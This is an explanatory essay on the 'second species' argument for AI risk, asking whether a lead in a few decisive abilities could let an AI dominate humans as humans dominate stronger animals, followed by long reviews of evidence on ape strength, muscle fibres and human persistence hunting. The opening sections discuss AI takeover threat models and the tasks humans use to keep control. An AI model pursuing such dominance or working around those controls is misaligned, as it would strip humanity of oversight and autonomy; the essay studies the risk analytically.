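# Human dominance over stronger, faster and keener-sensed animals, and what it implies for AI with uneven abilities

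## The argument that a few decisive abilities are enough

Many animals are stronger or faster than people, and many have keener senses. Chimpanzees reportedly do better than people on some tests of memory. Yet people decide how much land many of these animals have, how many of them there are and, for some species, whether any survive. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) argue from this that a species can prevail while being worse at most things, if it is far enough ahead at the few that decide the contest. If so, a machine might prevail over humans in the same way.

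An *ability profile* is a species' or system's levels on many separate abilities, such as strength, speed, smell and planning. An ability is *decisive* if a large enough lead in it settles a contest despite inferiority in the others. According to the argument, the human ability profile is poor in most respects but includes a large lead in one or more decisive abilities.

### Where the argument comes from

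The argument's best-known sentence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that surpass human minds: "Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but we have cleverer brains." Bostrom argued that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on the gorillas themselves, and that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on what machines did if machine brains came to surpass human brains in general intelligence.

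The comparison predates the book and appears in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Power of Intelligence* (2007), an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky described a long arms race in which predators evolved teeth and claws, prey evolved shells, horns and venom, and no species won outright. Then soft creatures appeared with none of these weapons and with fingers too weak to break a tree, and their descendants set off nuclear explosions. Bostrom (2009), in an essay also called *Superintelligence*, similarly credited human dominance to brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth.

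Human intelligence overcomes animals' physical advantages indirectly, through tools and organisation. The publisher's summary of Bostrom's book mentions bulldozers and knives, which are stronger and sharper than any animal's muscles or teeth. This is *compensation*, which means using a strong ability in place of a weak one to reach a result.

Bostrom sets out the longer chain of causes in the book's opening chapter. Human ancestors developed upright posture, opposable thumbs and fairly small changes in the size and organisation of the brain, which let people think abstractly, communicate complex thoughts and accumulate information over generations far better than any other species. Better technology followed, then migration out of the rainforest and savanna, then farming, dense populations and specialised skills. According to Bostrom, humanity a few hundred thousand years ago needed about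 a million years to add enough productive capacity to support one million more people at subsistence level. By 5000 BC the same increase took two centuries, and the world economy now grows by that amount every ninety minutes.

In the 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, defines the *gorilla problem* as the question of "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with machines of substantially greater intelligence. Russell told Danny Fortson in an interview about the book that the apes have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow".

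Russell also addressed uneven abilities. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase because intelligence has more than one dimension. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from his 2019 book, Russell replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for sequences of digits. By Kelly's reasoning, nobody could call humans smarter than chimpanzees. Russell called this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, which survive only because people allow it. He concluded that a machine need not exceed people on every dimension of intelligence to be a reasonable cause for worry. Whether chimpanzees do have better short-term memory is a separate question.

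*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) gave the argument its usual name, the "second species" argument. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can handle about as wide a range of mental tasks as a person.) The argument is that AI smarter than humans would stand to us as we stand to other animals, making humanity only the second most powerful species on Earth. In Ngo's wording, the machines would have to surpass people at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control", which is a narrower requirement than surpassing them at everything.

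AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* (2024), by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart, reduces the argument to three steps. The first is that humans dominate other species mainly because of their superior cognitive abilities. The second is that if another "species" with still better cognitive abilities appeared, humans would lose control of the future, and the future would lose most of its value. The third is that AI will become that species. The same page quotes Joe Carlsmith, who also writes on AI risk. He likes the argument as an aid to intuition but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

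Nothing in those three steps concerns muscles, noses or memory. Adding Russell's point about the chimpanzee produces a longer argument:

1. Humans are inferior to many animals on most abilities.
2. Humans nevertheless dominate those animals.
3. They do so because they have a large lead in a few abilities.
4. Dominance therefore takes only a large lead in the few abilities that decide the contest.
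5. An AI system could gain such a lead over humans while it remained worse than them at many other things.
6. Such a system could therefore come to dominate humans.

The claim that dominance needs only a few abilities is separate from the claim that humans are inferior to other animals on most traits. Inferiority can be measured, whereas the claim about dominance concerns how contests work. Dominance might need only a few abilities even if people turned out to be strong, fast and keen-nosed, though humans would then be a poor example of it.

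Another problem is that the abilities that gave people dominance over gorillas may not be the ones that would decide a conflict between people and an AI system. Gorillas cannot read people's plans or cut off their electricity, but people can do both to an AI system. Ngo's wording partly addresses this problem because it refers to whatever tasks humans now use to stay in control, but someone still has to identify those tasks.

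### What dominance means, and one way to measure it

*Dominance* in this argument is the power to determine another species' numbers, land and survival, whether or not anyone uses it. Humans dominate gorillas in a well-guarded reserve as much as they dominate a hunted herd. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines "power" similarly, as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. AI Impacts gives a more concrete version, that when people and other animals want the same land, the people tend to get it.

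Darimont, Cooke and colleagues (2023), in *Humanity's diverse predatory niche and its ecological consequences*, measured one part of this power, the number of species people take from the wild. They used records on 46,755 vertebrate species from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species. They counted any use that removes animals from wild populations as predation, whether or not it kills them, so trapping a bird for the pet trade counts, as does netting a tuna.

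People use 14,663 of these species, or 31%. Only about 55% of the used species serve as human food. The share used is highest in the sea, at 43% of the marine species assessed, against 35% in fresh water and 26% on land. Humans therefore use the largest share of species in the environment where their bodies are least suited to living, a clear case of other abilities compensating for physical limits.

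The team then compared people with 19 other predators of vertebrates, including jaguars, owls, killer whales and white sharks. For each predator, they counted the vertebrate species in its recorded diet and the species that people use within the same geographic range. Jaguars had 9 prey species. People used 2,707 species in the same area, about 300 times as many, including all 9 of the jaguar's prey. The smallest ratio in the comparison was about 5 to 1. Scimex's *Humans use or trade around a third of the world's animals*, a press release on the study, gives ratios of 80 to 1 for lions and 113 to 1 for great white sharks.

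These ratios compare one animal's diet with everything a global economy takes, including pets and medicines. Comparing only food is fairer and gives a range of about 4 to 122 times. The method is also coarse, because studies of predators' diets miss some prey, and a species that people use may live in only a small part of the predator's range. But the IUCN records leave out many human uses, so the human count is probably too low.

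The count is also limited as a measure of dominance because people can catch some members of a species without controlling whether the species survives. Assessors do not consider harvest a threat to the population for most ray-finned fishes, the largest group in the data. Darimont and colleagues found 1,859 species at risk of extinction for which human use is a recognised threat. That figure is a closer measure of power over survival, though it leaves out species that people endanger only by clearing their habitat.

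Darimont and colleagues attribute humans' wide reach to cognitive and cooperative hunting abilities that no other predator matches, and to the technology that grew out of them. Fishing nets, for example, exploit schooling, which otherwise protects fish. This explanation is the team's interpretation, since they used species counts to show how wide the human reach is but did not test what produced it.

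AI Impacts lists several objections to the idea that intelligence explains human dominance. Elephants are much cleverer than moths but don't obviously dominate them, and a calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic but doesn't dominate anyone. The objection most directly relevant to humans is that the decisive factor may have been the ability to communicate and to store information in culture and artefacts, rather than individual cleverness.

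The predation study offers some support for this. It cites a survey of about 800,000 kills by present-day subsistence hunters, which identified 504 vertebrate prey species. That is about 3% of the number humanity as a whole exploits, although these hunters have the same kind of brain as industrial fishing crews. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the survey covers only hunting and only the communities that researchers have studied. Still, the gap is large, and equipment and trade are the most likely explanation for most of it.

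Bostrom would probably accept much of this, since he listed the accumulation of culture among the results of a better brain. The disagreement is partly about whether the brain or culture deserves more of the credit, but it matters for AI. If accumulated culture was decisive, what large numbers of machines can store and share is more important than how clever a single machine is. Bostrom noted in 2009 that each new copy of an artificial mind, unlike a human child, could start out with all the knowledge of its predecessors.

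### How uneven abilities might add up to power

Predicting a winner from ability profiles requires a rule for combining the abilities. Three simple rules produce very different results. Suppose a species has ability scores a₁ to aₙ.

- The sum: the side with the higher total, a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ, wins. A decathlon works roughly like this.
- The weakest link: each side does only as well as its lowest score allows, so the side with the higher minimum wins. A diver with strong legs and an empty air tank is in this position. The low score is a *bottleneck*, meaning an ability so necessary to a task that weakness in it caps the whole performance.
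- The decisive ability: one score settles the matter, provided the lead in it is large enough. In a spelling contest between a professor and a weightlifter, nobody needs to know how much either can lift.

Take two invented species, scored out of 10 on four abilities.

| | Strength | Speed | Smell | Planning | Sum | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 19 | 3 |
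| Species B | 8 | 8 | 9 | 3 | 28 | 3 |
| Species A with tools | 9 | 8 | 4 | 9 | 30 | 4 |

If the total score decides, species B wins by 28 to 19. If the lowest score decides, the two species tie at 3. If planning decides, A wins by 9 to 3. The scores are the same in all three cases, so anyone who says that A "should" lose to B, or beat it, has already chosen a rule for comparing them.

Adding up abilities and judging by the decisive one are more similar methods than they look. If planning counts w times as much as each of the other abilities, A's total is 10 + 9w and B's is 25 + 3w. The totals are equal when w is 2.5, and A's is higher when w is greater. When nearly all the weight is on one ability, the weighted sum amounts to the decisive-ability rule. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much planning, or something like it, matters in a real contest between species.

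In the table's last row, species A compensates for its low strength and speed by using its planning to make spears and snares. The spears raise its effective strength from 3 to 9 and the snares raise its effective speed from 3 to 8, so A now wins by all three rules. This matters because the argument's claim that "humans are inferior" refers to bare bodies, while humans became dominant with equipment.

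Real abilities have no common scale. Nobody can say how much smell is worth one unit of strength, so adding abilities up or taking the lowest one gives an arbitrary result. The decisive-ability rule avoids this problem because it compares the two sides on only one ability. Kelly can therefore be right that intelligence has many dimensions, and AI could still be a risk. Russell agreed in 2022 that no single scale fits AI. He noted that a search engine has an excellent memory but cannot plan, and that the reverse is true of a chess program. He therefore did not expect a single moment when AI "exceeds human intelligence".

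### A factual reply and a conceptual reply

One objection to the argument is that humans are less physically inferior than it claims. The argument tends to compare people with a different animal for each trait, one for strength, another for speed and a third for smell, and no single animal is best at all of them. Even Bostrom's account includes bodily advantages, mentioning upright posture and opposable thumbs before the brain. The fingers that Yudkowsky describes as too soft to break a tree could still hold a stone.

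If this reply is right, humans are fairly good all-round animals with one outstanding ability, and their history doesn't show that a species can win while it is inferior at most things. The general claim about decisive abilities could still be true, but it would lose its main example. Researchers can settle whether humans are inferior by measuring each trait separately, and the answer may differ between strength and smell.

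The conceptual reply accepts that humans are physically inferior to many animals but disputes what this implies for AI. On this view, humans lead in general intelligence, which Bostrom describes as common sense together with an effective ability to learn, reason and plan "across a wide range of natural and abstract domains". This is a different kind of ability from smell. Planning let humans make up for their lack of strength, whereas no sense of smell, however keen, would let another animal make a snare. Human success would then show that a general ability beats a collection of special ones, but not that an AI system without general intelligence could prevail.

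Fortson describes an AI program that illustrates this reply. In a contest organised by several American universities shortly before Russell's book came out, the program and five experienced lawyers looked for loopholes in contracts. The program found 94% of the offending passages in 26 seconds, while the lawyers found 85% in an average of 92 minutes. The program could do nothing else, and Russell said that AI of this kind "couldn't plan its way out of a paper bag", so outperforming the lawyers gave it no power over anyone.

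Several prominent statements of the risk from AI already assume that the AI's abilities are general. Ngo takes "more intelligent" to mean better at "using generalisable cognitive skills to understand the world". In 2009, Bostrom defined superintelligence as a general intelligence that far outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) describes AI that substantially surpasses humans "in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. The conceptual reply does not apply to these versions. But they do not support the claim that a few abilities are enough, because the machines they describe surpass humans in many more.

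Many possible systems fall between the contract reader and a machine that is better at everything. Some might plan, write software and persuade people very well but fail at things most people find easy. A defender of the argument can say that learning, planning and communicating already make a short list, and that human generality consists of little more than these. The critic can answer that the list worked for humans only because their other abilities were good enough. Species A scored 3 for strength, but if it had scored 0 and had no grip, it could not have thrown the spear, however well it had planned the hunt. If that is right, a decisive ability decides a contest only when every other necessary ability is above some minimum. An AI system's weaknesses would then protect people only if they left a necessary ability below that minimum and neither tools nor human helpers could make up the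 difference.

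## Strength: humans against chimpanzees and bonobos

Bostrom's comparison of humans with other animals begins with muscles. Chimpanzees and bonobos are humans' nearest living relatives. Researchers have compared human muscles with those of chimpanzees since the 1920s, and with those of bonobos more recently. Early tests suggested that chimpanzees were three to four times as strong as people for their weight, and popular accounts later put the figure at five to eight times. Current estimates are about one and a half times.

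*Absolute strength* is the force or power an animal produces, such as how many pounds it can pull on a rope. *Mass-specific strength* is that force or power divided by the mass of the body or the muscle. Most well-known figures for chimpanzees are mass-specific, and they are easy to misread because a typical adult chimpanzee weighs only about 45 kg. If it is 1.5 times as strong as a person per kilogram, it pulls as hard as a person of about 68 kg. Matthew O'Neill, an anatomist who studies ape muscle, told Gizmodo that in many older studies humans and chimpanzees pulled similar loads in absolute terms.

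### The pulling tests

In 1923 the biologist John Bauman took a dynamometer, which measures pulling force, to the Bronx Zoo. According to *Interesting Tests*, a newspaper report from January 1924, most of the apes were frightened of the instrument at first, soon grew bored with it, and stopped pulling well short of their full strength. The exception was Suzette, a bad-tempered retired circus chimpanzee weighing 135 lb (61 kg), who braced both feet against the bars and pulled 1,260 lb. An average student of her weight could pull 332 lb from a similar position.

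Bauman returned in 1926 and recorded a one-handed pull of 847 lb from a large male named Boma. The strongest of the students he tested pulled 210 lb with one hand and 491 lb with two. *Apes and Men*, a newspaper summary of Bauman's 1926 paper, gives the chimpanzee's advantage as three or four to one. Walker (2009), in *The Strength of Great Apes and the Speed of Humans*, puts it at more than four to one after correcting for body mass.

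These ratios depend on the best pulls of two animals. John Hawks, an anthropologist, wrote in Slate in 2009 that Bauman thought agitation had contributed to the exceptional pulls, while later scientists tended to blame his clumsy procedure. Textbooks nevertheless repeated the number, and it grew over time. When a chimpanzee named Travis mauled a woman in Connecticut that year, experts told reporters that chimpanzees are five to eight times as strong as people. Hawks pointed out that a large man can bench-press 250 lb, so a large chimpanzee eight times as strong could bench-press 2,000 lb.

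Glen Finch tested eight captive chimpanzees at the Yale primate laboratory in 1943 and found that an adult male pulled about as much as an adult man. The chimpanzees were still stronger for their size, but nowhere near five times as strong. The animals were pulling a rope for food, and Walker thinks Finch could not persuade them to match the man. Both readings are possible, because a pulling test shows only the least an animal can do. Finch's chimpanzees may not have been very hungry, whereas Bauman's animal was furious.

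Later test results fell between the two. In *Study of Monkey, Ape, and Human Morphology and Physiology*, a report for the US Air Force, Edwards (1965) refers to a two-to-one chimpanzee advantage in arm strength. According to Hawks, bonobos in a 2006 study jumped a third higher than top human athletes.

The most detailed recent pulling test is a small part of *Exceptional Evolutionary Divergence of Human Muscle and Brain Metabolomes* (Bozek, Wei and colleagues, 2014), a study of body chemistry. The team built a sliding shelf with a handle on one side and adjustable hanging weights on the other. A chimpanzee or macaque pulled the handle to bring food on the shelf within reach. After each success the researchers added weight, and after several failures they added food. An electronic scale recorded the force, which the team divided by the animal's body weight.

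They tested 42 people, five chimpanzees and six macaques. The chimpanzees and macaques were on average almost twice as strong for their weight, although none of them had trained and the human group included five university basketball players and four professional climbers. However, about a third of the people were 13 or 14 years old, an age the team chose to correspond to that of the macaques and some of the chimpanzees.

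Bozek and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control how hard the animals tried, or correct for how each species' muscle is divided between its front and hind limbs. In *Jocks versus Geeks*, a commentary on the study, Roberts (2014) adds that the apparatus may have given differently shaped bodies different leverage. Low motivation would make the animals look weaker than they are, but the division of muscle probably made them look stronger, since chimpanzees have a larger share of their muscle in their arms than humans do.

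Dividing strength by body weight also favours small animals. A muscle's force depends on its cross-section, while its mass depends on its volume. Among animals of the same shape, force therefore rises with mass to the power ⅔, and force per kilogram falls with mass to the power ⅓. The macaques weighed 7 to 10 kg, about a seventh as much as the people, so with identical muscle they should be about 1.9 times as strong per kilogram. Their advantage may therefore not have required special muscle. For a 45 kg chimpanzee, the same rule predicts an advantage of only about 10%, so most of the chimpanzees' lead must have another cause.

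In *Chimpanzee super strength and human skeletal muscle evolution*, O'Neill, Umberger and colleagues (2017) reviewed the available tests and concluded that chimpanzees outperform humans by about 1.5 times on average, relative to body mass. Umberger said in UMass Amherst's *Chimpanzee ‘Super Strength’ and What it Might Mean in Human Muscle Evolution* that reaching this number "required a lot of analysis" because the subjects and procedures differed so much. The tests behind the average are flawed, but they are of several kinds, and the figure doesn't depend on Suzette's results.

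### Fast and slow fibres

Muscle consists of long cells called fibres, which come in two general types. *Fast-twitch* fibres shorten quickly and produce a lot of power, but tire soon. *Slow-twitch* fibres are weaker and slower, but use less energy and can work for much longer. Researchers can tell the two types apart by their different forms of myosin, the protein that drives contraction.

O'Neill and colleagues found that single muscle fibres from chimpanzees pulled about as hard and shortened about as fast as human fibres of the same type. But about 67% of the chimpanzees' fibres were fast-twitch, against roughly 40% in humans. Chimpanzee fibres were also longer, which lets the whole muscle shorten faster. In a computer model based on these measurements, a chimpanzee muscle produced 1.35 times the maximum dynamic force and power of a human muscle of similar size.

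The team had fibres from only three young male chimpanzees. Degens, Bobbert and Scholz (2025) tested the same idea on 49 bonobo and 85 human fibres in *A Comparison of the Force‐Velocity Relationship of Bonobo and Human Muscle Fibers*. They removed the fibres' membranes chemically, bathed the fibres in a solution that made them contract fully, and measured how fast they shortened against different loads.

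A muscle fibre pulls hardest when it isn't shortening and cannot pull at all at its top speed. Power is force multiplied by speed, so it peaks between these two extremes. Physiologists describe how force falls with speed using Hill's equation, (P + a)(v + b) = (P₀ + a)b, where P is force, v is speed, P₀ is the greatest force, and a and b are constants fitted to each fibre. The larger a/P₀ is, the straighter the force-speed curve and the more power the fibre can deliver.

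The bonobo fibres had a lower top speed than human fibres of the same type and produced less force per unit of cross-section. But a/P₀ was 80% higher in their slow fibres and 97% higher in their fast ones. These differences cancelled out, and the two species' fibres produced similar power for their volume:

| Power per litre of fibre (watts, at 15°C) | Slow-twitch | Fast-twitch |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 2.03 | 6.85 |
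| Bonobo | 1.99 | 7.73 |

In the table, power differs far more between fast and slow fibres than between species, so the mix of fibres matters a lot. If two muscles were made entirely of human fibres, one 40% fast-twitch and the other 67%, averaging the table's figures would give about 4.0 watts per litre for the first and 5.3 for the second, a ratio of 1.33. This is close to O'Neill's 1.35 partly by luck, since the simple average ignores fibre length and the different speeds at which fast and slow fibres reach peak power. But the calculation does show that an ape could be a third more powerful than a person without having better fibres of either type.

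All 49 bonobo fibres came from one old female that had died of heart failure, while the human fibres came from men aged 18 to 25. Age and illness may have weakened the bonobo's fibres, although Degens and colleagues cite evidence that such effects come mostly from muscle wasting. They also assumed that bonobos have the same mix of fibres as chimpanzees, without measuring it.

Degens and colleagues also argue against the rival explanation that apes can activate more of their muscle at once because their nervous systems inhibit it less. People can already activate at least 90% of a muscle. Activating all of it would add at most about 11% to their strength, too little to explain a difference of 50%.

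The evidence on the mix of fibre types is less consistent. Bozek and colleagues examined muscle from nine adult chimpanzees and could not distinguish its range of fibre types from that of humans. *Human and African ape myosin heavy chain content* (Queeno, Reiser and colleagues, 2023) sampled 35 hip and leg muscles from a gorilla, combined the results with similar chimpanzee data, and found that humans differed from the two apes by an average of 31% in slow-fibre content. Lifestyle is unlikely to explain this difference, because in studies of 2,033 people, exercise, bed rest, immobilisation and spaceflight shifted the slow-fibre share by between −9.3% and +2.3% on average. Queeno's study probably deserves more weight than Bozek's because it covers a broad sample of muscles, though those muscles came from one gorilla and O'Neill is a co-author.

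Those are leg muscles, but most of the strength tests involve pulling with the arms. *Elbow Extensor Muscles in Humans and Chimpanzees* (de Diego, Casado and colleagues, 2022) compared the triceps of five humans and five chimpanzees. The chimpanzees had more of the fastest type of myosin, 43% against 30%, but the difference in the slow type was small enough to be chance. The difference in size was much clearer, with chimpanzee triceps averaging 378 g and human triceps 165 g. The human donors were men aged 81 to 91, so this comparison exaggerates the gap, but de Diego and colleagues also cite the more general finding that arms make up 16% of a chimpanzee's body mass and 9% of a human's. Some of the chimpanzee's advantage in pulling on a rope therefore comes from having larger arms for its body size.

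### Power traded for endurance

Human legs show the reverse pattern. Marino, Sibson and Lieberman (2022) report in *The evolution of human fatigue resistance* that people have about 250 g of hind-limb muscle per kilogram of body mass and chimpanzees about 170 g. A walking chimpanzee also activates about twice as much muscle per metre as a walking person. Chimpanzees walk 2 to 4 km a day, while hunter-gatherers in the tropics average 9 to 15 km. The primatologist Richard Wrangham told Marino and colleagues that chimpanzees never run more than about 100 metres.

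O'Neill and colleagues propose that human ancestors lost maximum force and power over the past 7 to 8 million years because evolution favoured muscle that could contract repeatedly for a long time while using little energy. A muscle has limited room, so each slow fibre takes the place of a fast one. This trade-off is well established for single fibres but harder to find in whole bodies. Marino and colleagues describe an analysis of 600 world-class decathletes in which those who were good at one event tended to be good at the others too. Strong results in the 100 metres, shot put and long jump went with slower times in the 1,500 metres only among athletes of similar rank. Differences in motivation and anatomy further complicate comparisons between species. A trade of power for endurance is still the best available explanation because it accounts for the fibres, the legs and the walking distances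 together.

Bozek and colleagues suggest a second trade-off. They found that the chemistry of human muscle had changed about eight times as much as that of chimpanzee muscle since the two lines separated, and they speculate that human muscle came to use less energy, leaving more for a growing brain. If so, humans became weaker partly as a result of becoming more intelligent. Their data do not establish this, and they say that differences in muscle energy use between humans and other primates are unknown.

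Either trade weakens the claim that humans are simply inferior. A list that compares strength but omits endurance, which is useful in hunting, includes what humans gave up but not what they gained. The chimpanzee is also a poor example of a much stronger animal that humans dominate, because an adult human and an adult chimpanzee can pull roughly similar loads. However, pulling tests are weak evidence of how a fight would go, since the chimpanzee could also use its teeth.

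### Gorillas, bears and elephants

With much larger animals, though, absolute strength decides whether a person can hold one off or drag it away. The ⅔-power rule gives a rough estimate of how size affects strength. The table applies it to hypothetical animals that have human proportions and muscle and differ only in mass.

| Mass compared with a person's | An animal of about this size | Absolute force | Force per kilogram |
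|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Gorilla | 1.6 times | 0.8 times |
| 4 times | Large bear | 2.5 times | 0.6 times |
| 80 times | Elephant | 19 times | 0.2 times |

These figures are not measurements, because real animals have different limbs and muscle. The gorilla's figure is probably too low, since Queeno and colleagues found that gorillas share the chimpanzee's fast fibres and can weigh more than twice as much as the average human. Bauman held that, after corrections for size and muscle cross-section, people are stronger than hoofed animals and probably than most other species. Even if he was right, many animals, such as bears, are still far stronger than people because they are big, and their muscle need not be any better than ours.

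Strength is also a poor predictor of which animals people dominate. Humans control the land and survival of both chimpanzees, which they roughly match in a pulling test, and elephants, which are many times stronger. One reason, according to a remark by Milo Hastings quoted in *Apes and Men*, is that people and big cats seldom test their powers against each other except where "weapons and not strength decide the issue".

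## Speed: catching and killing animals that outrun us

Human sprinters are slow compared with many of the animals people hunt. *Ethnography and ethnohistory support the efficiency of hunting through endurance running* (Morin and Winterhalder, 2024) puts the top speed of elite sprinters at about 10 metres per second (36 km/h), which they can hold for some 20 seconds. A Thomson's gazelle reaches 26.5 metres per second and a cheetah 29. If a sprinter and a gazelle set off together at these speeds, the gazelle would be 330 metres ahead after 20 seconds.

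People have nevertheless run down deer, antelope and occasionally cheetahs on foot. They can do this partly because humans can run for hours in the heat and throw hard enough to wound an animal from a distance.

### How a slower runner exhausts a faster one

*Endurance pursuit*, also called persistence hunting, means following an animal, either running or mixing running with walking, until it is exhausted or overheated. In 1984 the biologist David Carrier proposed that humans evolved their unusual stamina for this kind of hunting. His theory depends on how different animals get rid of heat.

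Running muscles produce a lot of heat, and most mammals lose it mainly by panting, which requires quick, shallow breaths. Longman, Macintosh and colleagues explain in *Ultra-endurance athletic performance suggests that energetics drive human morphological thermal adaptation* (2019) that a galloping animal takes one breath per stride, so it cannot pant until it slows down. A pursued animal that keeps galloping therefore overheats, but if it slows to a trot so that it can pant, it is easier to catch.

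People avoid this problem because a two-legged runner can breathe at any rhythm and cools mainly through the skin. Human skin has about ten times as many sweat glands per unit area as a chimpanzee's, and it has so little hair that air easily reaches the sweat. Marino and colleagues report that people can sweat 2 to 4 litres an hour. That is 2 to 3.4 times the rate of the eland, an antelope that sweats better than most four-legged animals. Horses and camels also sweat, but from a different kind of gland, and their sweat evaporates from wet fur above the skin, which cools them less.

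By a rough calculation, sweating can remove the heat a hunter produces while running. Morin and Winterhalder estimate that a 50 kg hunter running at 10 km/h over natural ground uses 690 kilocalories (kcal) an hour, nearly all of which turns into heat. Evaporating a litre of sweat removes about 580 kcal, so evaporating 1.2 litres an hour would remove that heat. Some sweat drips off without cooling the body, and humid air slows evaporation, but a person can usually produce more than 1.2 litres an hour. The drawback is thirst, since a hunter of this size who sweats 2 litres an hour loses 4% of their body weight each hour.

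Human leg muscle also helps, because its slow-twitch fibres tire less quickly, although they make people weaker than chimpanzees. People can also tolerate some overheating. Marino and colleagues describe a 21 km road race in which runners with body temperatures above 39.5°C neither collapsed nor slowed down. The fastest sped up over the last kilometre with a body temperature of 40.6°C.

Most of the accounts of hunts that Morin and Winterhalder collected follow the same pattern. A hunter runs after an animal that is too far away to shoot or spear. The animal sprints off, then stops to rest, often in the shade. The hunter follows its tracks and arrives before it has recovered, so it sprints again. Each time, it lets the hunter come a little closer before it flees. Eventually it can no longer run, and the hunter kills it, often without a struggle.

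Many hoofed animals flee in an arc, so hunters who expect this can also shorten the chase by cutting across. Karoha, a San hunter in Botswana, ran 25.1 km after a kudu, a large antelope, and killed it 1.5 km from where he started. Bruce Winterhalder said in UC Davis' *This Olympics Season Explore the Latest Anthropology Research on Endurance Running* (2024) that some groups ran in relays and others posted someone on a hill to signal where the animal was going.

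### Tests of the heat advantage

Organised races provide the most direct comparison between people and a fast animal. *Are humans evolved specialists for running in the heat?* (Halsey and Bryce, 2020) used results from three annual events in which people run against horses with riders. The races were more than 30 km long and the data covered 260 people and 358 horses, according to *Heat affects the speed of horses more than humans* (2020), a University of Roehampton press release on the study. For each extra degree Celsius on race day, the horses' average speed fell by 0.11 km/h and the humans' by 0.07 km/h.

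Heat narrows the gap in speed between horses and people, but only slightly. The gap shrinks by 0.04 km/h per degree, so a day 20 degrees hotter would narrow it by 0.8 km/h. Horses were usually faster, although on the hottest days the quickest people nearly matched the quickest horses.

The races may understate how well a person would do when hunting a deer. The horses had to carry riders, but those riders could set a sensible pace, whereas a frightened deer sprints and stops. Horses also sweat, while deer cool themselves mostly by panting.

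In *Comparing walking and running in persistence hunting*, Hora, Pontzer and colleagues (2022) simulated 56,133 hunts with a model of how bodies gain and lose heat. They varied the hunter's speed, the prey's size and ability to sweat, the weather and the time of day. Hunters who walked succeeded 30–74% less often than hunters who ran or mixed running with walking. The walkers' successful hunts used 10–30% less energy but took twice as long and left them more exhausted.

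Walking worked best in hot, humid weather against prey that sweated little or not at all. An animal that sweats well is much harder to overheat. In earlier measurements that Hora and colleagues cite, running raised a gazelle's body temperature by up to 4.5°C but an eland's by less than 1°C. The team assumed that the hunter never loses the trail, so the simulations left out one of the hardest parts of a real hunt.

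### What a chase is worth

Sceptics have long objected that running uses more energy than walking, which would make endurance pursuit a wasteful way to get food. Morin and Winterhalder answer with a formula for the net energy a hunter gains per hour:

R = (E − ct) / t

Here E is the food energy in the animal, c is the energy the hunter spends per hour of pursuit, and t is the length of the pursuit in hours. Their main example is a gemsbok, a large antelope of southern Africa, with 160,436 kcal of edible food. They assume that three in four hunts succeed, so they multiply the length of each successful pursuit by 4/3 to account for the failures.

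In the first case, the hunter walks at 4 km/h and needs 8 km to exhaust the gemsbok. The pursuit lasts 2 hours, or 2.67 hours after the adjustment. Walking burns 234 kcal an hour, so R = (160,436 − 234 × 2.67) / 2.67, or about 59,930 kcal an hour.

Now suppose the hunter runs at 10 km/h and the faster chase exhausts the animal in 4 km. The pursuit lasts 24 minutes, or 32 after the adjustment. Running burns 690 kcal an hour, and R rises to 300,128 kcal an hour.

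| Pursuit | Distance | Time per kill, counting failures | Net return (kcal per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking at 4 km/h | 8 km | 2 h 40 min | 59,930 |
| Running at 10 km/h | 4 km | 32 min | 300,128 |
| Running at 10 km/h | 16 km | 2 h 8 min | 74,515 |

The runner in the second row uses about 370 kcal to gain 160,436 kcal, so the extra energy used in running hardly matters for prey this large, and time matters far more. The fivefold advantage comes from running 2.5 times as fast over half the distance, and the halved distance is an assumption. But running still beats walking in the last row, where the chase is twice as long as the walk. The advantage disappears only when the run is nearly 2.5 times as long as the walk, or about 20 km in this example.

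Failure has a similar effect. Running gives the better return if it shortens the pursuit by a larger factor than it lowers the chance of success. If walkers succeed 80% of the time and runners 40%, running is better when it takes less than half as long.

The table's second row is a very favourable case. Marino and colleagues report that recent endurance pursuits typically covered 15 to 30 km, partly walking and partly running slowly. Even a 30 km run at 10 km/h would return about 39,400 kcal an hour by the same formula, but few hunters would keep up that speed while looking for tracks.

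Estimates from actual hunts are often much lower. Morin and Winterhalder estimated returns for the 71 cases with enough information, though they often had to turn vague descriptions into numbers. Assuming 75% of hunts succeeded, hunters gained an average of about 4,400 kcal an hour from deer, 8,300 from elk and red deer, 53,600 from moose and only 270 from kangaroos. These returns largely overlap with those from other traditional hunting methods, so endurance pursuit was probably a reasonable choice in the right conditions, but not a uniquely good one.

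Hunters also have more than energy to consider. In *The fitness costs and benefits of hunter-gatherer locomotor engagement*, Brill and Dyble (2025) reviewed more than 900 documents on how hunter-gatherers move about, and found that the harms include injury and death, and the benefits include social status. A hunter might rationally refuse a chase with a high energy return because of the risk of a broken ankle.

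### How often people hunted this way

Morin and Winterhalder searched more than 8,000 travellers' accounts, missionary reports, anthropological studies and other documents for phrases such as "run down". They found 391 descriptions of endurance pursuit from 272 locations, on every continent except Antarctica. The earliest dates from 1527. Deer were the most common prey, with 154 mentions.

The hunts also took place outside hot, open country. About 40% of the descriptions come from forests, and 31% involve snow, where people on snowshoes or skis chased animals that struggled in deep drifts or broke through the crust. In snow, this equipment gave hunters much of the advantage that sweating gives them in the heat.

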